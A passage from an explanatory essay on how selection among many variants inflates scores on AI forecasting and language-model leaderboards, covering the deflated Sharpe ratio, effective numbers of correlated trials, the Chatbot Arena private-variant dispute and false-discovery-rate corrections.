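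Rewarding only the winner also gives contestants a reason to exaggerate their forecasts. In den Rooijen's simulations, the perfect forecaster went from winning no contests to winning 1.9% of them by pushing its forecasts towards 0% or 100%, as long as nobody else did the same.

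## How does finance correct for the number of strategies tried?

Traders met selection inflation early because a computer can backtest thousands of trading rules, simulating the profits each would have made on the same price history. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) demonstrated the problem in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, using about four years of randomly generated daily prices so that no rule could have a real advantage. They tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the entry day, the holding period, the loss that triggered an exit, and whether the rule bet on a rise or a fall. A test that treated the best version as the only one tried gave a probability below 1% that it had no real profit.

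Finance usually measures performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. Traders scale it to a year by multiplying by the square root of the number of returns per year. In forecasting, we can treat each question as a trading day and the edge on that question as the day's return. The Sharpe ratio is then the average edge divided by its standard deviation across questions, and multiplying it by the square root of the number of questions gives the number of standard errors between the edge and zero. The superforecasters' average market edge of 0.0173, with a standard deviation of 0.065, gives a ratio of 0.27 per question, or 2.0 standard errors over their 57 questions.

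### How long a record has to be

The minimum backtest length is the amount of data a researcher needs before the best of N worthless strategies stops looking good. A rule with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and its yearly ratio measured over y years has a standard error of about 1/√y. The best of N such rules will therefore show a ratio of about m(N)/√y, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N normal draws. Solving for y gives:

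minimum length in years = (m(N) / SR)²

Bailey and colleagues calculated that if luck alone should not produce a Sharpe ratio of 1, five years of data allow at most 45 independent trials, and two years only about seven. They also gave a simpler upper bound on the years of data needed, 2 ln N / SR², where N is the number of trials and SR is the ratio that luck alone should not produce. This bound is loose, giving 7.6 years instead of five for 45 trials and a ratio of 1.

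For forecasters, questions take the place of years:

minimum number of questions = (m(N) × spread / edge)²

With a spread of 0.065, the best of N variants that merely match the market will show the following edges, on average, at these numbers of questions:

| Independent trials | Edge of 0.020 | Edge of 0.010 | Edge of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| 50 | 55 | 215 | 855 |
| 100 | 65 | 265 | 1,065 |
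| 1,000 | 110 | 445 | 1,775 |

A team can easily run many trials. Bailey and colleagues noted that a strategy with seven on-off settings has 128 versions. A forecasting scaffold could have that many settings, such as whether to search the news twice or average several runs. If all 128 versions were independent and had no real edge, a team would need about 280 questions to bring the best one's expected measured edge down to 0.010.

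Bailey and colleagues called reaching the minimum length a necessary but not sufficient condition for a trustworthy result. At exactly that length, luck produces an edge of 0.010 on average. A similarly named formula, the minimum track record length, covers a single strategy and ignores the number of trials, as Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026) note in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*. By that formula, a measured edge of 0.010 needs only 117 questions to be significant at the 95% level, but this applies only to a variant chosen in advance.

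### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced a correction for the winner's own result. It allows for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. The first step is to calculate SR₀, the Sharpe ratio that the best of N unskilled trials would reach on average:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N e))]

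The second step is to compare the winner's ratio, SR, with that threshold:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ SR + ¼ (γ₄ − 1) SR²) )

| Symbol | In forecasting | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| SR | Winner's average edge divided by its per-question spread | 0.010 / 0.065 = 0.154 |
| T | Number of questions | 400 |
| N | Number of independent trials | 50 |
| V | Variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios | 1/399, from noise alone |
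| γ₃ | Skewness of the per-question edges (0 if symmetric) | 0 |
| γ₄ | Kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme edges are (3 for a bell curve) | 3 |
| γ, e | Constants, 0.577 and 2.718 | |
| Φ, Φ⁻¹ | Probability that a normal draw falls below a value, and its inverse | |

The square brackets hold an approximation of m(N) that is slightly too high, at 2.28 for 50 trials instead of 2.25.

Suppose a variant has an edge of 0.010 over 400 questions. If it was the only variant tried, SR₀ is zero and the edge is about 3.06 standard errors above it. The DSR is Φ(3.06) = 0.999, so the edge looks almost certain to be real. If the variant was the best of 50 independent trials, SR₀ is 0.050 × 2.28 = 0.114, which corresponds to an edge of 0.0074. The measured edge exceeds that threshold by only 0.0026, or 0.79 standard errors, so the DSR falls to Φ(0.79) = 0.79.

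The same correction works on Brier scores without a Sharpe ratio. If s is the standard error of the average edge, the deflated score is Φ(edge / s − m(N)). In the example this is Φ(3.08 − 2.25) = 0.80, which differs slightly from the earlier result because of the approximation. This version is easier to use on a leaderboard because s can come from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of related questions.

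A score of 0.79 does not mean the variant has a 79% chance of beating the market, because that chance also depends on how many of the 50 variants had any skill, which the formula leaves out. Researchers usually require a score of 0.95. With 50 trials on 400 questions, a variant would need a measured edge of 0.0128 to reach that score. With an edge of 0.010, it would need about 650 questions.

The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is stricter than an ordinary test that allows for 50 trials. The chance that at least one of 50 unskilled variants shows an edge of 0.010 or more is 1 − 0.99895⁵⁰, or about 5%, so the ordinary test would put an edge of 0.010 on the border of significance. The DSR puts it well short of significance because it uses the noise in one variant's score, which varies more than twice as much from contest to contest as the best score of 50.

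Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* instead converts the Sharpe ratio into a number of standard errors and adjusts its p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least that extreme. For N independent trials, Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, give the adjusted value as 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten trials, a p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.40. The researcher then applies a "haircut", reducing the Sharpe ratio to the value that would have the adjusted p-value in a single test. In the forecasting example, the two-sided p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.10, and the haircut reduces the edge from 0.010 to about 0.005. Larger edges shrink by a smaller percentage because they are less likely to be due to luck.

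### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, López de Prado and co-authors also proposed a way to test the selection procedure itself. It needs a table with the result of every variant on every question, and it works as follows:

1. Divide the record into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
2. Choose half of the blocks and find the variant with the best average on them.
3. Rank that variant among all the variants on the other half. Its relative rank ω runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).
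4. Calculate λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)), which is negative when the variant ranks in the bottom half.
5. Repeat for every way of choosing half of the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which λ is zero or negative, meaning that the winner on one half did no better than the median variant on the other. If all variants are equally good, this probability averages about 50%, because winning on one half doesn't help predict performance on the other.

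Koshiyama and Firoozye criticize the method for joining blocks out of time order, so that a strategy may be chosen on later data and ranked on earlier data. They also object that the splits reuse the same blocks many times, so the 12,870 splits amount to far fewer independent tests. The order matters less for forecasters, provided that each block keeps related questions together. Otherwise, questions about one election could help choose the winner on one half and then confirm that choice on the other. ForecastBench's two-week rounds would make natural blocks, but entries that joined at different times did not answer the same rounds. A lab that has scored all its variants on the same resolved questions has the complete table of scores that the method needs.

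A winner's score can be inflated even when the probability of overfitting is low. In the earlier example of 50 variants on 400 questions, the standard error was 0.00325. If the spread of true skill is also 0.00325, the winner on one half of the questions will fall below the median on the other half in about a fifth of splits. If the spread is 0.010, this will happen in only two or three splits in a thousand, yet the winner's score will still be inflated by 0.0023. On a board that ranks weak models from 2023 beside the strongest of 2026, almost any winner will beat the median, so comparing the winner with the other leading entries would be more useful.

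Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, ran into this problem with a language model that searched for stock-trading strategies. The search had an overfitting probability of only 0.01, but the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18 on later data. The winner kept its rank because most other candidates were losing money.

### What changes when the returns are forecasts

Yes-or-no outcomes make these formulas only slightly less accurate over hundreds of questions, because averages over that many questions are close to normally distributed. Dividing the edge by its spread is a bigger problem. In trading, doubling the stake doubles both the average return and the risk, so dividing return by risk makes strategies comparable. In forecasting, the same division rewards staying close to the market price.

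In the earlier example, the market puts an event at 60% and its true probability is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected edge of 0.010 and a spread of 0.092, for a Sharpe ratio of 0.11. A forecaster who says 61% has only about a fifth of that edge, 0.0019, but the spread shrinks to 0.0092, so the Sharpe ratio nearly doubles to 0.21. A leaderboard should therefore rank entries by edge and use the deflated Sharpe ratio only to judge whether an edge could be luck.

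Errors are most skewed for forecasts of unlikely events. If the market says 5% and a forecaster correctly says 2%, the forecaster gains 0.0021 on 49 questions out of 50 and loses 0.0579 on the other. The skewness is about −6.9 and the kurtosis about 48. On 400 such questions, the deflated Sharpe ratio gives an average record, tested alone, a score of 0.94 with its correction for skewness and kurtosis and 0.98 without it. The correction depends on the record including some of the rare losses. There is a 13% chance that none of the first 100 events happens, in which case every gain is identical, the measured spread is zero and the Sharpe ratio is infinite.

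Questions that overlap in time violate the formula's assumption that results are independent. Santoni and colleagues note that the deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for skewness and kurtosis but not for correlation between successive returns. One remedy is to replace T with the number of independent questions that would carry as much information. With the groups of ten questions and the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, 400 questions count as about 210 independent ones.

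The number of trials, N, is the hardest input to find, because outsiders rarely know how many variants a team tried. It also isn't obvious whose trials to include. Koshiyama and Firoozye ask whether analysts who study the same data should be penalized for each other's tests. For someone looking at the top row of a public leaderboard, every row counts, plus any discarded entries that were scored on those questions. When N is unknown, the best option is to calculate the result for several values. For the edge of 0.010 the scores are:

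| Independent trials | 400 independent questions | 400 questions worth 210 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.21 |

In the middle column, the score drops below 0.95 once there are more than seven trials. A team that won't publish its number of trials could at least publish this break-even number, which readers could compare with their own guess of how many trials the team ran. The table treats trials as independent, and variants that share a language model count as fewer independent trials.

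Some researchers calculate V from the observed differences between trials, which mix luck with skill. If the 50 variants have a true-skill spread of 0.010, this raises the threshold from an edge of 0.0074 to one of 0.024, and a variant with a real edge of 0.010 would have almost no chance of passing. Using the variance expected from noise alone avoids the problem. Santoni and colleagues tested this approach in simulated markets where they knew which strategies had a real edge. At their standard difficulty setting, the deflated Sharpe ratio ranked a strategy with a real edge above one without 98.8% of the time. The researchers work for Minerva, a company that runs a backtesting platform, but the deflated Sharpe ratio did about as well in the simulation as the company's own composite score. On the platform's real backtests, between 60% and 95% of the deflated Sharpe ratios were reported as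 exactly zero, depending on the type of strategy. The researchers therefore used the number of standard errors instead of the probability to tell near misses from strategies that fell far short.

Bailey and colleagues showed that choosing the strategy with the best backtest can lead to losses when good and bad periods tend to offset each other. In one simulation, they forced every strategy to have the same average return over the whole record, so those that did best in the first half did worst in the second. This offsetting has no obvious counterpart in forecasting questions, so a lucky winner should fall back to its true skill on average, not below it.

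### How trading studies used these tools in 2026

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (*Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, 2026) tested whether language models that read company news could predict stock returns. They logged every filter, model and strategy they evaluated, and had reached 545 trials when they tested their planned strategies on 139 days of data from 2026. Over that period, the best of 545 unskilled strategies would have an expected Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year. The highest observed ratio after costs was 1.50 per year, and no deflated score exceeded 0.024.

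Correcting for all 545 trials was probably too harsh. Dehkordi and colleagues made their choices using 2025 data and kept the 2026 outcomes sealed until they had frozen their plan, so luck in most of those trials could not have carried over into the test. But the conclusion holds even without the correction, because a ratio of 1.50 over 139 days gives a score of about 0.87, still short of 0.95.

The language model in Gencay's system could build strategies only through a fixed set of tools, and the system automatically logged every strategy the model evaluated. After 102 logged trials, the threshold had reached 1.21, and the best strategy had a ratio of 1.69 and a score of 0.86. The strategy's failure on later data supported the decision not to certify it. Gencay also corrected a simple buy-and-hold stock portfolio for the 102 trials, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. Nobody had picked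 that portfolio from among the 102, so Gencay treated 0.99 as the right figure. For the same reason, a human baseline that a leaderboard chose in advance should not be corrected for the number of AI entries.

These corrections don't detect leaked answers. Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's return, and it got a Sharpe ratio of about 35 and a perfect deflated score of 1.00. A pastcasting system whose search tool returns articles published after a question resolved would pass too.

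*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a different safeguard, a program that lets a language model propose trading rules, refuses near-duplicates so that each trial is a distinct idea, and allows the final holdout to be used only once. One rule had Sharpe ratios near 3 in both earlier stages but 0.26 on the holdout. Zhang also tested 138 hypotheses on hourly bitcoin contracts at Kalshi, a prediction market. Only one passed, and it relied on trading volume from the same period it was meant to predict.

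Trading studies often don't disclose how many strategies they tried. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on language models in trading, with the list of papers, coding rules and hypotheses fixed in advance. Of the 75 papers that included a trading test, 39 didn't discuss the number of trials, six mentioned the issue without giving a number, 23 gave a count, and seven (9%) reported a result corrected for multiple trials.

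Of the 23 papers that gave a count, 13 counted repeated runs of the same system with different random seeds, not the systems the researchers tried before choosing that one. Repeated runs measure how much a system's results vary. With those counts excluded, 17 papers (23%) disclosed the size of their search or corrected for it. Zhang had predicted that fewer than 10% of papers would report a count, and recorded the prediction as wrong even with the seed counts excluded.

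The papers came from one curated collection, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Language models classified the papers, and a second pass on 18 of them agreed with the first on 89% of the judgments about trials. Zhang sells research tools in this area but published the classifications and supporting quotations for others to check. The distinction between seeds and searches also applies to forecasting teams. A team that averages five runs of one scaffold has made one trial, but a team that submits the best of five runs has made five trials.

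## How many independent attempts do many similar variants amount to?

These corrections need a count of independent trials. Counting every variant in a lab's logs gives too high a number, because variants of one forecasting system resemble each other and so have fewer separate chances to score well by luck. But teams publish few of the variants they try, so counting leaderboard rows often gives too low a number.

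### Luck that every variant shares

Suppose a team's N variants are equally good, and the measured edges of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The luck in each score then has two parts. One part is common to the whole family, such as an election result that all the variants missed, and the other belongs to one variant alone. If s is the standard error of each score:

measured edge = true edge + s × (√ρ × F + √(1 − ρ) × Z)

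F is a normal draw that is the same for every variant, and Z is a separate draw for each. Adding the same F to every score doesn't change which score is highest, so only Z helps a variant win. F averages zero over many contests, which leaves:

inflation = s × √(1 − ρ) × m(N)

With a correlation of 0.8, the factor √(1 − ρ) is 0.45, so the inflation in the earlier example, the best of 50 variants on 400 questions, falls from 0.0073 to 0.0033. Four independent variants would produce about the same inflation, so the effective number of trials is four. A thousand variants with this correlation are equivalent to eight or nine independent ones. The deflated score of a 0.010 edge rises from 0.80 for the best of 50 independent variants to 0.98 for the best of 50 correlated ones.

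The factor shrinks slowly, though. It is still 0.71 at a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation has to reach 0.99 before nine tenths of the inflation disappears.

Research on combining forecasts uses a different count, which measures how much averaging reduces noise. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the errors of agents running the same language model correlated at 0.68, so ten of them had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The average of N forecasts whose errors have correlation ρ is as noisy as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. When a team instead picks the best of ten variants, the same correlation leaves about three effective trials, and that number keeps growing as the team adds variants. Using the averaging count on a leaderboard would make the correction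 for selection bias too small.

### Twenty-seven private variants

The best-documented case of private testing of many variants comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers and a statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified private variants by collecting votes from January to March 2025 and asking the anonymous chatbots who had made them. It found 27 from Meta before the Llama 4 release and ten from Google, plus 16 more from Meta on a separate board for models that read images. According to the paper's conference abstract, one provider tested 27 variants before publishing a single model, which took second place.

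In the researchers' simulation, a company that tested 20 variants and published the best gained about 50 points. Their summary of findings gives the earlier figure of about 100 points for ten variants, but their detailed account of the simulation supports the smaller figure. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. In its simulation, the best of 50 variants gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes this gain as an order of magnitude smaller than the 100 points. LMArena has a stake in the dispute, and so do the researchers, several of whom work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

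LMArena and the researchers disagree mainly because LMArena simulated 50 identical variants, while the researchers simulated variants that differed in true skill. Any gain in LMArena's simulation came from luck, but a company that picked the best of the researchers' variants was often picking a better model. For 50 identical variants, the researchers calculated a gain of 17.7 points, using the upper bound √(2 ln N) as the multiplier. The exact multiplier of 2.25 gives 14 points, which is close to LMArena's 11.

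The researchers' other calculation gave the variants a true-skill spread of 20 points, compared with a standard error of 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The gain from 50 variants is about 56 points under their formula and 47 with the exact multiplier. Under the formula for unequal entries in the earlier section on selection inflation, about 43 of those 47 points are real skill and four are inflation. LMArena argues that a benchmark is meant to find the better variant.

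LMArena is right about how much a published score overstates the published model's skill. The larger figure matters for comparing companies, because a company that tests 27 variants shows its best variant, while a rival with one entry shows a typical one. LMArena says any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, but the researchers found that only some providers seemed to know this.

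LMArena also argues that inflation fades as new votes arrive. If a provider tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena plans to label the model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes. New votes do reduce the inflation, but slowly if the score keeps counting the old ones. After 3,000 votes during selection and 2,000 afterwards, three fifths of the original inflation would remain.

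The researchers also entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the gap was ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlapped. LMArena was right, but a company can still benefit from that noise if it can discard the lower score.

### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants a provider could have tested without undermining its published lead. In their model, a provider scores k variants privately and submits the best, which the leaderboard shows beside a fixed rival from another provider. Any two variants' scores have correlation ρ_w, and each variant's score has correlation ρ_b with the rival's.

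The test asks whether the lead could have arisen if none of the variants were better than the rival. Luck has its best chance when all of them are exactly as good as the rival. The probability that the best variant then leads by more than m is:

P(lead > m) = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ_w))^k]

Leads are in units of one score's standard error, and G is the whole family's shared luck relative to the rival. For a given G, each variant's lead is below m with probability Φ(…), and all k leads are below m with probability Φ(…)^k. Averaging over G accounts for some families being luckier than others.

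Yang and Chen used Meta's 27 variants as a reference number, but they examined different leaderboards. With ρ_b at 0.5, a variant chosen in advance needs a lead of 1.645 standard errors to pass at the 5% level, and the best of 27 independent variants needs 2.90. The table gives the lead that the best of 27 correlated variants needs and two versions of the effective number of trials. The last column uses the square-root factor.

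| Correlation between variants | Lead needed (standard errors) | Independent variants needing the same lead | Independent variants with the same inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 | 10 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 | 7 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 | 4 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 | 3 |

Testing 27 correlated variants requires the same significance threshold as testing about 5 to 19 independent ones, but it inflates the winner's average score only as much as 3 to 10 would. The counts differ because the variants' shared luck averages out over many contests, while in a single contest they can all be lucky against their rival, and a significance threshold has to allow for that. The last column is for subtracting the expected inflation, and the one before it is for testing whether a lead is real.

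The sensitivity curve shows the largest number of hidden variants at which a given lead would still pass the test, depending on how similar the variants are. Yang and Chen applied it to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by their average on six tests. The top model led the next provider's by 2.61 standard errors. That lead would pass with up to 13 hidden variants if every pair correlated at 0.42 or more, 17 at 0.56, 30 at 0.71 and 165 at 0.86. Allowing for errors in the estimated standard error and correlation with the rival reduced these limits to 7, 8, 11 and 30. With that allowance, the lead would pass with 27 variants only if every pair correlated at 0.85 or more, and none of the comparable public families they measured met that condition.

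The curve uses the lowest correlation between any two variants, not the average. A family of 20 near-copies and one unusual variant has a high average correlation, but the unusual variant still gives the provider another separate chance to get lucky. The curve also assumes that the provider fixed its variants before seeing any scores, so the guarantee doesn't cover a provider that designs its next variant after seeing results.

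Hidden variants made no difference to most of the ranking, because 391 of the 394 leads between neighboring models from different providers failed the test even with no hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

The same calculation works for forecasters if the market price is the rival and the correlation is between the variants' edges. An edge of 0.010 on 400 independent questions is 3.08 standard errors above zero. It would remain statistically significant after accounting for selection among up to 49 independent hidden variants, about 115 whose edges correlate at 0.5, or roughly 3,000 at 0.8. An edge of two standard errors, about the size of the superforecasters' lead over the market, would remain significant with only two independent variants, or three at a correlation of 0.8. Similarity between variants helps little when the edge is that small, because luck shared by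 all the variants could easily produce it.

### The correlation has to be that of the ranked score

Yang and Chen trained one family of variants themselves, five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model, and tested them on MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice questions) and GSM8K (1,319 school math problems). The correlation between these variants was 0.90 or 0.46, depending on how they measured it. The variants' results on single questions correlated at 0.94 on MMLU and 0.40 on GSM8K. Pooling all the questions gives 0.90 because most of them are from MMLU.

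But a leaderboard that averages the two test scores gives them equal weight. GSM8K has a tenth as many questions, so its score is much noisier, and it contributed 91% of the variance in the average. The correlation of the ranked score was therefore 0.46, close to GSM8K's. The square-root factor is 0.32 at the pooled correlation of 0.90 and 0.73 at 0.46, so using the pooled correlation would give less than half the true inflation.

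ForecastBench has the same structure. Its market half has only 57 of the superforecasters' 578 questions, but it accounts for about 90% of the variance in the overall score if question scores are equally spread in both halves. Suppose a company's variants correlate at 0.9 on dataset questions and 0.4 on market questions. Pooling all 578 questions gives a correlation of 0.85, but the variants' overall scores correlate at about 0.45. For a board like this, the correlation should be calculated separately for each half, then averaged with each half weighted by its share of the variance.

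Those shares also depend on whether questions are independent. When Yang and Chen resampled MMLU's 57 subjects as whole blocks, the correlation of the average rose from 0.46 to 0.92, because whole subjects were easy or hard for all five variants. MMLU then accounted for 87% of the variance. ForecastBench's dataset questions might have a similar effect, so anyone estimating the correlation there should also resample whole groups.

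If a board ranks by edge over the market, the correlation that matters is between the variants' edges, not between their forecasts or Brier scores. Suppose the market price is 60%, one variant forecasts 65%, another forecasts 55%, and the event happens. Both variants were too low, by 35 and 45 points, so their errors look alike. But the first has an edge of 0.0375 and the second an edge of −0.0425. Edges correlate only when variants differ from the price in the same direction.

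If all the scores are equally noisy, the model used by Yang and Chen gives the correlation between two variants' edges over the market as 1 − (1 − ρ_w) / (2(1 − ρ_b)), where ρ_w is the correlation between the variants' Brier scores and ρ_b is their correlation with the market's. If ρ_w is 0.9 and ρ_b is 0.85, the edges correlate at only 0.67.

### Estimating the number from published forecasts

When a leaderboard publishes every entry's forecasts, anyone can estimate the effective number of trials among those entries with a bootstrap:

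1. Calculate each entry's edge on every question that all the entries answered.
2. Subtract each entry's average edge from its results, so that all entries have the same average of zero.
3. Resample whole groups of related questions, using the same draw for every entry, and record the highest average.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The mean of the recorded values is the inflation if all entries were equally good.
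5. Divide that mean by the standard error of a typical entry, and find the N whose multiplier m(N) matches.

A result of 0.0033 with a standard error of 0.00325 gives a multiplier of about 1, so the entries count as four independent trials. Using the same bootstrap draw for every entry preserves the correlations between entries, so there is no need to assume that the correlations are all equal. For leaderboard operators who can see every candidate, Yang and Chen recommend a similar bootstrap that divides each result by its standard error so that the noisiest entries don't dominate.

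A quicker method comes from genetics, where researchers run many related tests. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives Nyholt's formula for the effective number of independent tests among N, 1 + (N − 1)(1 − V/N). V is the variance of the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. When all pairs correlate at ρ, this becomes 1 + (N − 1)(1 − ρ²). For 27 variants with ρ = 0.56, the formula gives 19, compared with 14 in the table, so it overcorrects. *Detection of false investment strategies using unsupervised learning methods* (López de Prado and Lewis, 2019) gives an algorithm that estimates the number of uncorrelated trials behind a trading strategy.

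All these methods need the variants' results, which are not published for hidden variants. A company's public entries suggest how similar its private ones are, but the private set may include a quite different variant. Entries from different rounds are also a problem because they share few questions. On Chatbot Arena, where two models seldom get the same prompts, Yang and Chen found correlations of about zero between scores from the same provider. Meta's 27 variants there probably counted as nearly 27 independent attempts, while 27 forecasters that answered the same ForecastBench round would count as fewer.

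### Why forecasting systems resemble each other

Variants that share a base model inherit its knowledge and its blind spots. In 12 public families, Yang and Chen found average correlations of 0.66 to 0.86 between variants in the same family, compared with 0.50 between models from different providers. The correlation also depends on how the variants are trained. Among variants they trained from one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the median correlation was 0.56 for training on example answers and 0.81 for training on preferences between answers.

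Forecasters built on different base models can still make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three different companies. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. Overlapping training data is one possible reason. But Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answer close to 50% would have a correlation near 1 on that measure, so the correlation between the models' edges is probably lower than 0.77.

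News sources have a similar effect, because systems that search the same sites find the same articles and miss the same developments. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus bot tournament. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model that Mantic had fine-tuned for forecasting differed more. Mantic did the research in advance and saved it in fixed prompts, so the models probably read the same material, which may explain some of the agreement.

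Market prices are the most direct cause of similar forecasts. On ForecastBench's tournament board, two systems that stay close to the supplied price will have almost the same Brier scores. Their edges over the market can still be unrelated, because those come only from their small departures from the price. Staying close to the price limits the inflation of the winner's edge mainly by making each system's edge less noisy. If both systems adjust the price in the same way, for example by moving every forecast towards 0% or 100%, their edges will be similar too.

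In the Mantic study, Aitchison and colleagues also scored all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among the five models and picked the best mixture on the same 113 questions. The winning mixture's score is therefore somewhat inflated. But the mixtures all reused the same few forecasts, so they amounted to far fewer than 101 independent trials.

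## Which entries beat the market price after correction for many tests?

The corrections so far apply to a single winner. Finding out which entries on a whole leaderboard beat the market price takes a separate test, with its own p-value, for each entry. An entry that is only as accurate as the market has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, so if 500 entries were all only as accurate as the market, about 25 would appear to beat it.

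### Two error rates

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, distinguish two ways of limiting such mistakes. The family-wise error rate is the probability that a set of tests produces even one false finding. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all the findings. If R is the number of findings and V is the number of false ones:

family-wise error rate = P(V ≥ 1)

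false discovery rate = E(V / R), where V / R counts as 0 if there are no findings

When no entry has an edge, every finding is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of at least one false finding. The two rates differ when some edges are real. A procedure that typically reports 40 winners, two of them false, has a false discovery rate of about 5%, but it almost always reports at least one false winner.

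Benjamini and Hochberg consider it important to control the family-wise error rate when researchers will choose one treatment from those that beat the standard one, because a single false finding can decide the choice. A headline about the one AI that beats the market is a similar case. The false discovery rate suits screening, where researchers follow up many candidates and can tolerate a few false leads.

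Three procedures are common, and each starts from the p-values of all m tests:

- Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05/m.
- Holm sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.05/m, 0.05/(m − 1) and so on up to 0.05. It stops at the first one that misses its threshold.
- Benjamini–Hochberg compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/m, starting from the largest. Once a p-value meets its threshold, it and all the smaller ones count as findings.

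Bonferroni and Holm limit the family-wise error rate to 5%, and Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate to 5%. The table applies them to six invented entries, each with a standard error of 0.00325, as in the earlier 400-question example.

| Entry | Measured edge | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.024 |
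| B | 0.0077 | 0.009 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.027 |
| C | 0.0063 | 0.027 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.0061 | 0.031 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | 0.047 |
| E | 0.0055 | 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | 0.054 |
| F | −0.0008 | 0.600 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.600 |

Without correction, five entries beat the market. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0083 for every entry, so only A passes. Under Holm's method, B also passes, but C fails, so D, E and F fail too. Benjamini–Hochberg starts from the other end of the list. F and E fail, but D passes, so A, B and C pass too, even though C misses its own threshold.

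The procedure uses the loosest p-value cutoff that keeps the estimated share of false findings within 5%. With a cutoff of 0.031, six entries without an edge would produce 6 × 0.031 = 0.186 false findings on average. Four entries pass, so the estimated share is 0.186/4, or 4.7%. This is D's q-value, the lowest false discovery rate at which the procedure would still accept D.

Benjamini and Hochberg compared their correction with Bonferroni's on a trial of two heart attack treatments that measured 15 outcomes. The reduction in deaths had a p-value of 0.0095. This was above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033 but below 0.0133, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the fourth-smallest p-value.

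### Tests that share questions

The original proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure assumed independent tests, but entries on a leaderboard often answer the same questions. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a lucky result for an entry with no edge must not make good results for the other entries less likely. Comparisons of many treatments with one control group usually meet this condition.

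The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure assumes that tests are independent or positively dependent, and comparisons of many forecasters with one market price may be neither. If one entry's forecast is above the price and another's is below it, an outcome that helps one hurts the other. For such cases, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This divisor is 2.45 for six tests and about 6.8 for 527. The correction works under any dependence, but in the example none of the six entries passes it, including A, which passes Bonferroni.

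*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) tests only whether the best of many models beats a benchmark. It uses the kind of bootstrap described earlier for counting effective trials. Each draw gives the highest average edge that would appear if every entry merely matched the benchmark. The p-value is the share of draws in which that maximum is at least as high as the winner's actual edge. Unlike Bonferroni, which counts fifty near-copies as fifty separate chances, the test accounts for similarity between entries.

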